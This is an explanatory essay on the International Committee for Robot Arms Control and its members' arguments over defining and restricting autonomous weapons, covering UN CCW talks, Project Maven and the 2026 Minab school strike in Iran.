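# The International Committee for Robot Arms Control after its founding: Lucy Suchman, Elke Schwarz, Frank Sauer, Mark Gubrud and other members

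## How did ICRAC grow, and what did it mean by an autonomous weapon?

The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) is a non-governmental committee of experts who want international limits on military robots. Its main concern is autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once a person has activated them. ICRAC is separate from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a much older humanitarian organisation that also works on this issue.

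The physicist Jürgen Altmann, the philosophers Peter Asaro and Rob Sparrow, and the roboticist Noel Sharkey founded ICRAC in Sheffield, England, in September 2009. In their short, cautious founding text, the *Mission Statement* (2009), they asked governments to start discussing arms control for robots. They proposed that the discussion "should consider" banning armed autonomous machines, limiting remotely operated ones, and banning robot space weapons and nuclear-armed uncrewed systems.

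### From four founders to about forty members

A workshop in Berlin in the autumn of 2010 brought more people into ICRAC. The organisers, at Altmann's university in Dortmund, planned to invite most of the academics who had written on the ethics, law or security of uncrewed vehicles. They also wanted some people from military research and planning and from the Red Cross, as well as a few politicians or their staff and a few campaigners. *Arms Control for Robots* (2010), an announcement by the funder, Bundesstiftung Friedensforschung, dates the meeting to 20–22 September, while ICRAC dates the resulting Berlin Statement to October.

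The statement passed by majority vote, and ICRAC recorded that participants disagreed about its wording and about the underlying ethics and strategy. Some participants could not vote because of their employers. Twenty-one people signed the statement. Besides the four founders, they included Mark Gubrud, a physicist then at the University of Maryland; Frank Sauer, a political scientist at the Bundeswehr University in Munich; and Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster. Wendell Wallach of Yale's bioethics centre, Steve Wright of Leeds Metropolitan University and Samantha Rennie, a consultant to charities and foundations, also signed.

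The Berlin Statement is much firmer than the Sheffield one. The signatories declared it unacceptable for machines to "control, determine, or decide upon" the use of force, and wanted a named human being to be legally accountable for each such decision. They wanted a treaty that would prohibit armed autonomous robots, restrict remotely operated ones by range, payload, endurance and number, and limit very small armed machines. In 2010 they were as concerned with ordinary piloted drones as with hypothetical autonomous robots. The later debate is about autonomy, and the demands for limits on remotely operated and very small machines have largely dropped out of it.

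ICRAC then moved into campaigning. *Autonomy in weapons systems*, a Non-Proliferation eLearning teaching unit built on Sauer's work, credits ICRAC and other worried scientists with prompting Human Rights Watch to assemble a coalition of non-governmental organisations. Sauer has been an ICRAC member since 2010, so this is partly the group's own view of its influence. The coalition became the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, now usually called Stop Killer Robots, and ICRAC was among its founding members. The campaign's first goal was to get autonomous weapons onto the United Nations' disarmament agenda in Geneva.

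In May 2014 states held their first multilateral meeting on autonomous weapons, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers and whose members decide by consensus. Sharkey (2014), in *ICRAC celebrates successful fulfillment of its 2009 mission*, counted 87 participating countries at the four-day meeting. ICRAC members made statements every day on legal, moral, technical and operational questions and took part in three lunchtime events. Sharkey debated the roboticist Ron Arkin on whether such weapons could obey the laws of war, and Asaro spoke on the morality of the decision to kill. Five participants, Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, the Holy See and Pakistan, called for a ban. Many more spoke in favour of "meaningful human control", the standard that a person must exercise real and informed control over each use of force. The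 British group Article 36, which includes ICRAC member Richard Moyes, had introduced that phrase.

Members also wrote for individual governments. In 2018 the Heinrich Böll Foundation in Berlin published *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a report to the German government by Amoroso, Sauer and colleagues, a five-member task force that Sauer led. All five belonged to ICRAC. They defined an autonomous weapon by its "critical functions", selecting and engaging targets, and set out five levels of human control over them. At level three, software selects the target and a human must approve it before the attack. They advised Germany to press for an international ban and to allow its armed forces nothing beyond level three, with a regulated exception for defensive systems that react to incoming military objects.

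By September 2025, ICRAC's published membership list had 38 names, eight of them in the leadership. Asaro was chair, and the vice-chairs were Suchman, Altmann and Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London. Sharkey had become emeritus chair. ICRAC's page still showed the same people in those posts in May 2026. An older list shows Sharkey as chair and Suchman and Schwarz as ordinary members.

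Twenty-eight of the 38 members list a university as their affiliation. Their fields range from robotics and computer science to law, philosophy and international relations. The other ten include staff of Article 36, the Dutch peace organisation PAX and Mines Action Canada, a New Zealand Green politician, and people from technology companies. Nine members list the United States and nine the United Kingdom, in a few cases jointly with another country. The membership is geographically narrow for a group that addresses all governments. Only four members list a country outside Europe, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Those countries are Mexico, Jamaica, South Africa and Brazil, the last two in joint listings.

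Scholars who have studied ICRAC, one of them a member, think its success changed it. They argue that the academics persuaded diplomats to take up their concerns, and that dealing with diplomats then turned a scholarly collective that cared a good deal about its own process into a more conventional civil-society organisation. The 2025 list fits this account only in part. Three of the eight leaders are liaisons to Stop Killer Robots, as one would expect of a campaign group, but most members are still professors, and the arguments that set ICRAC apart from other campaigners come from their research.

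Gubrud's name is missing from both lists. He was still a member in May 2014, when The Verge Today's *What happened at the UN killer robot debate* quoted him on the first CCW meeting. Eleven months later he delivered the group's opening statement at the second meeting, but *ICRAC opening statement to the 2015 UN CCW Expert Meeting* (Gubrud, 2015) identifies him as an "ICRAC guest", so he had apparently left between the two. By then he had done more than anyone else in the group to work out what it was trying to ban.

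### Gubrud's Principle of Human Control

Gubrud finished a doctorate in experimental physics in 2010 and by 2013 was a researcher in Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, according to a biography from ASU College of Law (2013). He had presented the first version of the Berlin Statement to the workshop. About two years later, he explained the thinking behind it in *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict*, an essay on ICRAC's website. He described the essay as his personal view and said ICRAC had not endorsed it.

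He started from the slogan "machines shall not decide to kill", which he called the Principle of Human Control, and he wanted ICRAC to declare it as new. He thought it was consistent with existing law but did not follow from it, because the threat it answered had not existed when that law was written. Most opponents of autonomous weapons were instead trying to show that the weapons would break international humanitarian law, which limits how wars may be fought and protects people who are not fighting.

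Gubrud went through the two rules on which they relied. The principle of distinction requires the parties to a conflict to tell civilians from combatants and to attack only military objectives. Machines are bad at this. But people also make mistakes, in smoke or under fire, and the law does not demand perfection of them. A commander who knows a machine's limits could accept a calculated risk of error, much as a commander does when sending soldiers. The argument then becomes one about how good the machine is and how much risk is acceptable, and it is not obvious that a ban would come out of it. (Suchman holds that the trouble with distinction goes deeper than accuracy.)

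Proportionality forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. It looks harder to automate, but Gubrud pointed out that commanders have little objective basis for judging what is "excessive" beyond examples and precedents, which a programmer could put in a database. Later review keeps human judgement in check and could do the same for a machine's output.

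Both rules also depend on comparing weapons. A robot able to recognise one particular person would probably kill fewer bystanders than a 500-pound bomb dropped on a house, so a lawyer who cares only about civilian harm ought to prefer the robot. Gubrud cited the treaty banning cluster munitions as a precedent. It exempts certain weapons that carry fewer than ten submunitions, each designed to detect and engage a single target, because they endanger civilians less than the older kind. By that logic, a weapon with better sensors would be exempt, and it may well be autonomous. He concluded that if poor discrimination were the real objection, the remedy would be to regulate the weapons and wait for the technology to improve.

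He thought the main thing at stake was control over conflict itself. Wars have so far consisted of deliberate human acts, and they end when people decide they have had enough. Machines built to carry out military doctrine would have no such stopping point. Systems designed by opposing teams could also set off violence that nobody intended.

So Gubrud's definition covered machines that initiate force, whether lethal or non-lethal, against people or property, including other machines. He included property because "violence commits us", meaning that a robot that fires on another robot may start a fight that people then have to finish. He also argued that a commander could not solve the problem by accepting responsibility in advance for whatever the machine might do within a given area or period. He called this a pretence of responsibility, because the commander cannot foresee the circumstances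 of each attack.

He allowed one exception, for weapons that defend against missiles or shells that are seconds away, when a person has no time to choose each shot. He thought the case for letting these weapons fire automatically was so strong that no credible treaty could forbid it. The system would have to stay off until there was warning of an attack, and fire only at munitions coming towards a place or vehicle with people in it. A human would have to supervise it throughout and be accountable for failing to step in. Read literally, these conditions would exclude an automatic gun protecting an uncrewed ship.

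The exception rests on military need, the kind of argument the principle was supposed to exclude, and makers of other fast weapons can also claim need. The Berlin signatories anticipated this and rejected any claim that robots must be free to fire in order to defend themselves. A larger problem is that a declared principle binds only those who share it, and Gubrud admitted that nobody could prove his from law, philosophy or science. In September 2026 Russia's delegate to a CCW preparatory meeting accepted that existing humanitarian law applies to these weapons but saw no convincing argument for anything further, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Gubrud's principle gives such a government no reason to change its position. The Böll task force had used the kind of argument he distrusted, claiming, among other things,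 that autonomous weapons could not comply with humanitarian law for the foreseeable future. That argument is relevant to a government that accepts the law, but it becomes weaker as the machines improve.

### The trouble with "semi-autonomous"

In November 2012 the US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, the first openly declared national policy on these weapons. It defines an autonomous weapon as a system that, once activated, can "select and engage targets" without a human operator having to intervene again. *The Problem of Defining Autonomous Weapons* (Conn, 2016) notes that this includes systems that a human supervises and can override. Three senior officials must generally certify a new autonomous weapon before development and again before fielding, though the department can waive this in an emergency. Semi-autonomous weapons, which are "intended to only engage" particular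 targets or specific groups of targets that a human operator has selected, need no such certification.

Gubrud (2015), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, liked the first definition because it replaced arguments about free will with the question of whether a human has to do anything more. He objected to the second because it depends on the word "selected", and the directive defines target selection only as determining that a target "is to be engaged". This leaves unclear whether an operator selects a target by naming it or by giving its type, location or behaviour, and who selects the target if the weapon finds several candidates and can hit only one. Selection can also happen before the weapon starts searching. A semi-autonomous weapon may therefore search for, detect, identify and rank targets by itself and still avoid certification, because a human in some sense chose the target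 beforehand.

Three weapons show the difference this makes. Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that shoots down missiles approaching a ship. In a promotional video from its maker, Lockheed Martin, the Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile (LRASM) steers around unexpected threats, searches for an enemy fleet, identifies the ship it will attack and plans its final approach, all without contact with any human decision-maker. The third is an ordinary drone whose crew watches a video feed and decides when to fire.

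| Weapon | Under the US directive | Under Gubrud's line |
|---|---|---|
| Phalanx gun in automatic mode | Autonomous, human-supervised | Autonomous, but allowed as last-moment defence |
| LRASM | Semi-autonomous | Autonomous, and banned |
| Remotely piloted drone | Not autonomous; at most semi-autonomous | Under human control, so outside the ban |

The directive attaches the more worrying label to the gun, which can only defend the ship it sits on, and the milder one to the missile, which searches for a ship to attack. Gubrud had asked officials in 2013 whether LRASM counted as autonomous and got no answer. John Markoff of the *New York Times* later obtained confirmation that the Pentagon classed it as semi-autonomous. In Gubrud's view, the missile plainly makes a decision. Its computers compare noisy radar and infrared signals with a database and produce a score, and the threshold for attack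 has to be below certainty or the missile would never hit anything. The officer who launches it chooses a description of a ship, but software decides whether the object it detects fits that description.

The drone's place in the table depends on how much its crew decides. If software finds and ranks the targets and the crew only says "Go", Gubrud would call the system "nearly autonomous", since an engineer could easily remove the need for that signal. He wanted an operator to take deliberate action at every choice between targets, with an encrypted record to prove it. He and Altmann had already written a working paper on how to check compliance with a ban. The Böll report's level three, where a human approves what the software has picked, describes this kind of system, so ICRAC's members have not all set the threshold for autonomy in quite the same place.

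Paul Scharre, a principal author of the directive, and Michael Horowitz defended the semi-autonomous category. They proposed defining it by whether a human has decided to engage the targets, and using the word "decision" only for people. They also pointed to a German torpedo from the Second World War that homed in on propeller noise. If that torpedo was an autonomous weapon, such weapons are eighty years old and the alarm about them is "a lot of fuss for nothing".

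It is a fair objection, and Gubrud accepted its premise. Under his rule, which he called "autonomy without mystery", any system that operates without further human intervention is autonomous, including many existing homing missiles. He proposed a treaty that would list the types states may keep, set limits on each, and prohibit missiles that hunt for their targets, such as LRASM. No permitted system could search for a generic class of target or rank targets according to the situation. This moves the dispute from the definition to the list of exemptions, and he expected states to bargain over that list. Under the Pentagon's approach, the same dispute depends on how officials interpret the word "select", and they can settle it without telling anyone. Gubrud seems to have the better of the argument on this point. Sauer came to think that it had been a mistake to define a category of weapon at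 all.

### The definition states now use

States took until 2026 to agree on a description of what they were discussing. UN documents use the term "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS. The CCW's group of governmental experts (GGE on LAWS) characterised them in its December 2025 draft, *Rolling text* (2025), as a functionally integrated combination of weapons and technological components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. In November the treaty's members extended the talks to 2028 without committing themselves to binding rules (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026), so this remains a working definition for now.

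The wording partly answers Gubrud's complaint. According to a UN transcript, the Dutch chair put on record that it depends on what a system is capable of doing and that the purpose of the system's design is irrelevant. This rules out the American test of what a system is "intended" to do. He added that a system still counts as autonomous when humans choose only a category of targets and the system picks the individual objects within it. But a weapon appears to fall outside the definition if it is confined to a "specific group of targets" that the attackers have themselves identified, such as a particular formation. An LRASM left to choose one ship from a fleet that officers have already located might therefore again not count as autonomous, although a strict reading of "capable" would include it.

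States have not defined selection either. Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, noted in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026) that the experts had spent two years on whether to include the word "identify", dropping it in May 2025 and restoring it that December, without settling what the activity consists of. In military practice, selection is a chain of steps shared by people and machines. Sari's proposed test is who determines the specific object the weapon will strike, which is close to the question Gubrud put to the Pentagon in 2015.

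In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), written in August about the draft then under discussion, the Red Cross called the definition workable and urged states not to narrow it. But it objected that the draft lacked a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and a rule limiting the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. It thought such objects much less likely to turn out to be civilian when the weapon strikes. Under these rules, then, a navy could in principle keep using LRASM, the weapon Gubrud most wanted to ban.

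## Why does Lucy Suchman doubt that a machine can tell who may be attacked?

Lucy Suchman is an anthropologist who studies how people work with machines. She spent twenty years at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center before taking a chair at Lancaster University. In *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987), she argued that plans and rules never fully specify the actions they guide. People following a rule have to work out what it requires in circumstances its writer did not foresee. For example, people understand that a sign asking for quiet in a hospital corridor does not forbid a nurse from shouting for help, even though the sign does not mention this. Suchman regards this vagueness as useful because it lets a short rule cover many situations, provided the people applying it are competent.

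Her interest in military computing is just as old. In 1983 she was a founding member of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a group concerned about the growing reliance on computers to control nuclear weapons.

### The 2016 argument

In April 2016 she brought the two subjects together in a briefing paper for the CCW's third meeting of experts, *Situational awareness and adherence to the principle of distinction* (Suchman, 2016). Situational awareness is the military term for an accurate understanding of the surroundings in which one acts. She argued that the laws of war assume soldiers have it and never spell out what it consists of. Her reasoning runs like this:

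1. Nobody can list the conditions of combat in advance, so a soldier under orders has to judge whether the situation at hand is the kind the rule is about.
2. The principle of distinction is a rule of this sort, and the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions essentially defines a civilian only as someone who is not a combatant.
3. A machine acts on conditions that its designers must specify beforehand and without ambiguity.
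4. The law contains no definition of a civilian that a programmer could turn into such a specification. A machine therefore cannot comply with the principle, and states should prohibit weapons that select and attack people by themselves.

Like Gubrud, Suchman thought the difficulty lay in the word "select". Sensors at the time could recognize a human being, but a weapon would also have to distinguish fighters from civilians and notice when a fighter is wounded or surrendering. Most fighters in current wars do not wear uniforms. Face recognition needs either a database of known people or a profile of what a suspect looks like, and profiles produce false matches. Opponents also work hard to defeat any assumption about how they will behave. Her doubts did not extend to weapons that react to an incoming uncrewed device, because that signal is unambiguous.

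The negative definition of "civilian" is less of an obstacle than Suchman made it, because a machine could in principle learn to recognise combatants and treat everybody else as a civilian. But "combatant" is just as hard to define when fighters don't wear uniforms. A man with a rifle may be a fighter or may be guarding his goats, and the difference is what he is doing and why.

Suchman took a further argument from the computer scientist David Parnas, who in 1985 criticised the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. Testers can use simulations to check that a program does what its specification requires, but not that the specification fits the situation in which the program will have to work. Engineers normally find that out by using a system, watching it fail and revising it, which nobody could do with a nuclear war. Suchman thought the same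 was true of any complex weapon with deadly consequences.

### What machine learning has changed

In the briefing, Suchman made the conceptual claim that no specification can capture the judgement that distinction requires. She also made an empirical claim, that AI had made no progress on situational awareness in unpredictable surroundings, whatever its progress elsewhere. She presented her case as resting on evidence rather than principle, but she also called the problem unsolvable, which no evidence about the machines of 2016 could have established.

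The claim of no progress is now out of date, although Suchman repeated it when she restated the briefing for *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), edited by Bächle and Bareis. General-purpose AI models can compare a satellite photograph, a map and a website and detect conflicting information about a building, without anyone first defining what a school is. The US military already uses some of these capabilities. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that language models such as Anthropic's Claude scan and summarise documents for the Maven Smart System, the military's main targeting software. Analysts can also use computer vision to find changes between satellite images. Noticing a change and looking up what it means is a good part of what most people would call awareness of a situation.

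The third step of the argument is also weak, because it describes software made of explicit rules, while a modern model learns from examples. Suchman anticipated this objection in a 2016 footnote, replying that learning systems still depend on "specified data formats", while people can take in anything. The 2025 version replaces "specified data formats" with "datasets", which makes the reply weaker, and it is weaker still for models trained on a large share of the public internet.

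The argument still holds in a narrower form, because somebody has to decide which examples count as combatants. A model trained on those decisions will reproduce them, and it will do well on tests that use the same labels even if the labels are wrong. Parnas's distinction applies here as much as it did to missile defence. Skill with documents also doesn't show that a machine can tell a fighter from a farmer in a village where both carry rifles. Suchman put the burden of proof on those who think it can, and that still seems right.

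### Accurate aim and correct identification

Suchman's *Algorithmic Warfare and the Reinvention of Accuracy* (2020) examines Project Maven, which the Pentagon announced in April 2017 to automate the analysis of drone video. The software was meant to detect and classify objects and alert analysts. Its promoters said this would make targeting more accurate. Suchman thought they were confusing how precisely a weapon hits the point it is aimed at with whether that point is a lawful target. A missile can become accurate to within a metre without its users knowing any more about who is standing at the point it hits.

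Suchman used figures from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism on US drone strikes in Pakistan between 2004 and 2015. Of the 3,341 people killed, 52 are listed as high-value targets, 534 as civilians and another 190 as children. The remaining 2,565, more than three-quarters, are listed only as "other". They were not necessarily civilians, but the size of this category shows how little anyone could say about most of the dead. During this period John Brennan, President Obama's counterterrorism adviser, was praising drones for their ability to tell a terrorist from an innocent civilian.

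To produce the labels Maven needed, people sorted 150,000 images by hand into 38 categories, which the Pentagon did not disclose. One press report mentioned an "ISIS pickup truck". Software can learn to recognise a pickup truck, but Suchman wanted to know what made one an ISIS truck. Even Eric Schmidt, who chaired a Pentagon advisory board and approved of the project, had said that terrorism was hard for machine learning because it is rare, so there are few examples to learn from.

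A strike in Syria in October 2019 fits her distinction well. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that, while US special forces were raiding the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven's software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack on it. According to the survivor, Barakat, the vehicle was carrying three farm labourers home from an olive press. His two friends died and he lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. If Barakat is right, the software's success in detecting the vehicle helped to kill people who had nothing to do with the raid.

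In the spring of 2018, some Google employees protested against the company's contract for Maven's image labelling. That May, academic researchers, including Suchman, publicly supported them. The text she cites for the researchers' position lists her as first author. They said that further automation could only worsen a drone programme that was already arguably illegal. On 1 June Google announced that it would not renew the contract when it ended in March 2019. The press had been covering the employees' protest since March, so it is hard to know how much the academics influenced the decision. Palantir, a data-analysis company, and Anduril, an arms maker, took over the work.

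### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, in southern Iran. The strike killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children, according to O'Connor (2026) in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, though other counts differ slightly. The missiles seem to have hit the site their operators chose, which records wrongly listed as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard.

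*Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarises what officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review told Bloomberg about the causes of the strike. Walls and separate entrances had cut the school off from the neighbouring base by about 2017, and a satellite image from 2018 shows a soccer pitch and playground markings. An analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. The school had its own website and appeared on Google Maps. Staff nevertheless entered the location into Maven with other candidates, and it came out as a recommended target for the first day. Some users had expected Maven to flag outdated records, though it is not clear why.

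CNN's sources put more of the blame on commanders. They said that senior officials had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency", and that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained such alerts, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). This seems to conflict with the Bloomberg account, in which people relied on software to warn them and it did not. The accounts could both be true if they describe different people or systems.

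Palantir, which makes the Maven Smart System, told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. In March, officials had told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was an unlikely cause and that the error was probably human. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, so nearly everything known about the causes comes from anonymous sources. In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, because it had not done everything feasible to verify the target.

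The strike closely matches what Suchman described in 2020, an accurate hit on a place that its attackers had wrongly identified. It gives much less support to her 2016 argument. Maven is a decision-support system, which proposes or ranks targets while people formally decide. People had also made the original misidentification, years earlier. Correcting it did not require subtle judgement on the spot, and an internet search might have been enough. Albergotti's sources defend AI on these grounds, arguing that human analysts missed evidence that software would probably have caught.

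Palantir has since added features that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. These features have reportedly caught some anomalies. By November the company was promoting its software as a way to protect civilians (TIME, *Palantir's New Pitch*, 2026). So armed forces and their suppliers do improve targeting software by using it in real attacks, seeing it fail and revising it, which Suchman had thought impossible for deadly systems.

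### Is it enough to do better than people?

People misidentify targets without AI too. In 1988 the overwhelmed crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. In 2010 US forces in the Afghan district of Uruzgan killed 23 unarmed civilians after a network of drone operators, analysts and ground troops had mistaken them for a threat. A defender of autonomous weapons can therefore accept everything Suchman says about interpretation and still reply that a machine does not need to understand what a civilian is, as long as it attacks fewer civilians than people do.

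This is the best reply to Suchman, and it shows that the standard she set in 2016 was too high. She wanted proof that designers could encode distinction "reliably and unambiguously", but no soldier is that reliable and, as Gubrud pointed out, the law does not require it. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller has complained more generally that critics measure these weapons against an idealised human soldier. Suchman responded in the Maven article that people make such mistakes because the situations are ambiguous, and that a programmer cannot specify those situations either. Her argument shows that machines will also make mistakes, but not that they will make more than soldiers do.

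A stronger answer is that the reply is a prediction that armed forces have done little to test. Shabibi found no evidence that Maven had reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards. Fewer people are now available to check, because the Pentagon's teams for reducing civilian harm have shrunk by about 90% in recent years. The team at Central Command, which ran the Iran campaign, went from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams looked at the Minab site before the launch.

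The number of attacks matters as well as the error rate. Suppose that software cuts the share of wrong targets from 2% to 1% but lets a force strike 3,000 targets in the time it once needed for 1,000. The number of wrong targets rises from 20 to 30. These percentages are hypothetical, but the United States and Israel did strike more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month. Albergotti compares autonomous weapons to self-driving cars that have fewer fatal accidents than human drivers, but accepts that automation could produce deadly errors at scale. Suchman warned in 2016 that speed would take away the time people need to judge a target, and Bloomberg's sources said that the pace of the first day in Iran had done so.

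### Control over going to war

Suchman's more recent work is less concerned with how good the machines are. In *Imaginaries of omniscience* (Suchman, 2022), she criticised the Pentagon's ambition to have complete, real-time awareness of every region where it operates. An influential military model describes combat as a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. She argued that this model treats the ambiguities of life on the ground as noise from which a clear signal can be extracted, given enough data. In her view, the Pentagon's ambition helps to keep American interventions destructive and to produce new enemies. She called for a situational awareness that recognises how ignorance helps to perpetuate militarism, and she wanted it to inform a public debate about demilitarisation.

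In her chapter in Bächle and Bareis's collection, she applies this to the campaign's main demand, meaningful human control over weapons. She still supports the demand, and cites Sharkey's view that approving a target picked by software does not amount to such control. (The Böll task force would have allowed that arrangement.) But she thinks the demand leaves unchallenged a larger assumption, that armed forces can wage war rationally and under control. She wants to extend the demand to the decision to go to war.

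Her example is the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Katharine Gun, a translator at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, leaked an American request for help in spying on UN delegates, whose support the United States wanted for the war. A newspaper published the request and people around the world held enormous protests, but the invasion went ahead. Suchman concluded that control over force requires institutions that can hold governments to account for starting wars as well as for how they fight them. Such control might also include refusing to use any weapon in an illegal war.

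She does not describe such institutions in any detail, and Iraq is a difficult example for her because the US Congress and the British House of Commons, both elected, voted for that war. The aftermath of Minab supports her argument better. In March 2026, more than 120 Democrats in the House of Representatives asked the defense secretary what part Maven and other AI tools had played in identifying the school as a target. In July, lawmakers demanded the investigation's findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). By September, officials were telling Bloomberg that the report had been nearly complete for months, but the Pentagon had still not publicly answered the question about AI.

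## Why does Elke Schwarz think automated killing weakens moral judgement?

Elke Schwarz, a political theorist and now a vice-chair of ICRAC, was speaking for the group at the CCW by August 2018. While Suchman asks what a machine can know about the people it might attack, Schwarz is more interested in how working with the machine affects people's judgement. In her book *Death Machines* (2018), she argued that technology turns ethical questions into technical ones, so that a discussion of whether to kill somebody tends to become one about how accurately a weapon can do it.

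### Arkin's case for machines without fear

Schwarz's main opponents think that machines could make war more humane, and the best known is Ronald Arkin, the Georgia Tech roboticist who debated Sharkey in Geneva. In 2013, Arkin argued in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* that robots might eventually kill fewer civilians than soldiers do. Soldiers commit atrocities out of revenge, fear and frustration, or because their superiors want a high body count. A robot feels no anger, and because it does not have to protect itself, it can hold its fire when a target's identity is uncertain. It can also combine information from more sensors than a person can follow. Arkin blamed the *Vincennes* disaster on people clinging to their first interpretation of events, which a robot need not do. If such a robot obeyed the law better than people do, he thought there might be a moral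 duty to use it.

Arkin's own system was a prototype that his laboratory had tested only in simulation. He expected success "not soon and not easily", and only in narrow situations in wars between states. He also supported a moratorium on deploying such weapons until they met international standards. He and Schwarz therefore disagree more about whether a machine that kills without emotion is desirable than about the weapons of 2013.

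### What happens to the operator

Governments often answer worries about autonomous weapons by promising to keep a human in control. In *The (im)possibility of meaningful human control for lethal autonomous weapon systems* (2018), Schwarz replied that agreeing on such control might help settle who is legally accountable, but that the ethical problem would be harder to resolve. She developed this argument at length in *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control* (2021).

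Schwarz starts by rejecting the idea that a weapon is simply a tool that serves its user's purposes. That idea describes a rifle reasonably well, but an AI targeting system shapes the operator's decision beforehand by collecting the data, selecting what to show and offering a few options. Her argument therefore covers decision-support systems as well as weapons that attack by themselves.

Schwarz takes her account of moral responsibility from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. To take responsibility for a decision, people have to see themselves as moral agents and know enough to foresee the likely results. They also have to reach the decision by a process that is their own, free of undue pressure. Schwarz thinks deference, opacity and speed each undermine these conditions.

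Schwarz draws on a briefing that Sharkey wrote for the CCW in 2018 to explain why people defer to machines. People make routine decisions by quick, automatic reasoning and save slow deliberation for unusual or weighty ones. When they reason automatically, they play down doubt and ignore missing evidence. People who work with computers under time pressure tend to reason this way and stop looking for information that contradicts the machine, which psychologists call automation bias. Schwarz adds, from Suchman's work on interfaces, that people readily credit a machine with intentions and expertise when they cannot see how it works. She also describes a fatal Tesla crash in 2016, in which the car failed to recognise the white side of a trailer against a bright sky. The driver was relying on the car and was too distracted to brake.

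Opaque software makes it harder for operators to know when to object. A soldier who receives an order usually knows something about the commander's experience and prejudices, and can question an order that seems to reflect them. To question software in the same way, an operator would need to know what data its makers trained it on. Schwarz's example is the vision systems in self-driving cars, which were less reliable at recognising pedestrians with darker skin. Operators might learn a system's weaknesses through training and experience, but engineers keep updating the software, so that knowledge may become outdated.

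Speed is another problem, though it is the main reason for buying these systems. The US Army wanted its ATLAS programme to let ground vehicles find, identify and engage targets three times faster than crews could by hand. When a recommendation is useful for only a few seconds, the operator is under pressure to act on it. Over time, Schwarz expects a "de-skilling" of moral faculties, in which people who seldom have to make hard decisions about killing become less able to make them.

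### Do operators really defer to machines?

Research on automation mostly supports Schwarz's claim that people defer to machines. Her chief critic, Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law at Copenhagen, summarises much of it in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023). He reports that a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey found that expertise did not protect operators from complacency, that teams were as prone to it as individuals, and that warning people to check the machine did not prevent it. The problem typically arose when people had several tasks competing for their attention. A later review of medical research suggested that better software can make the problem worse, because users who trust a system are less likely to notice when it fails.

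Schwarz's evidence about weapons is thinner. She cites an "influential" 2017 study, a master's thesis, in which military personnel attributed a mind and agency to autonomous weapons. But people can believe that a weapon has a mind without deferring to it. A Bloomberg report that she cited later is stronger evidence. It described people using Project Maven's software to sign off as many as 80 targets in an hour, or one every 45 seconds. That leaves very little time for deliberation, although the figure doesn't show how many approvals were wrong or how much checking others had already done.

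People also make the opposite mistake of trusting machines too little, which Heller calls undertrust. The *Vincennes* crew ignored information from their ship's combat system that the airliner was climbing. In 2017 the captain of another American warship, the USS *John S. McCain*, distrusted a new navigation system that had proved unreliable, and the ship collided with a tanker. So Schwarz goes too far when she writes that the outcomes are "invariably skewed in favour of machine decisions".

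Undertrust doesn't make the human operator an effective safeguard, though. Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets and 50 of them are wrong. An operator who approves everything catches none of the errors, while one who rejects a tenth at random catches about five but also rejects about 95 correct targets. An operator is useful only if they can tell which proposals are wrong, and Schwarz's points about opacity and speed are reasons to doubt that they can.

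Her claim about de-skilling has much weaker support. She cites no study that follows operators over months or years to see whether their moral judgement declines, and an experiment on deference during a single task cannot show such a decline. The claim is a plausible guess about what happens to people who stop practising a difficult skill.

### Killing as a system

Schwarz and Neil Renic, an ethicist of war who also belongs to ICRAC, later extended the argument from individual operators to whole organisations. In *Crimes of Dispassion*, a fairly direct answer to Arkin, Renic and Schwarz (2023) accept that rage and fear cause atrocities but argue that some of the worst killing in modern history was calm, organised and methodical. Taking emotion out of war might reduce killing driven by rage and fear while making methodical killing easier.

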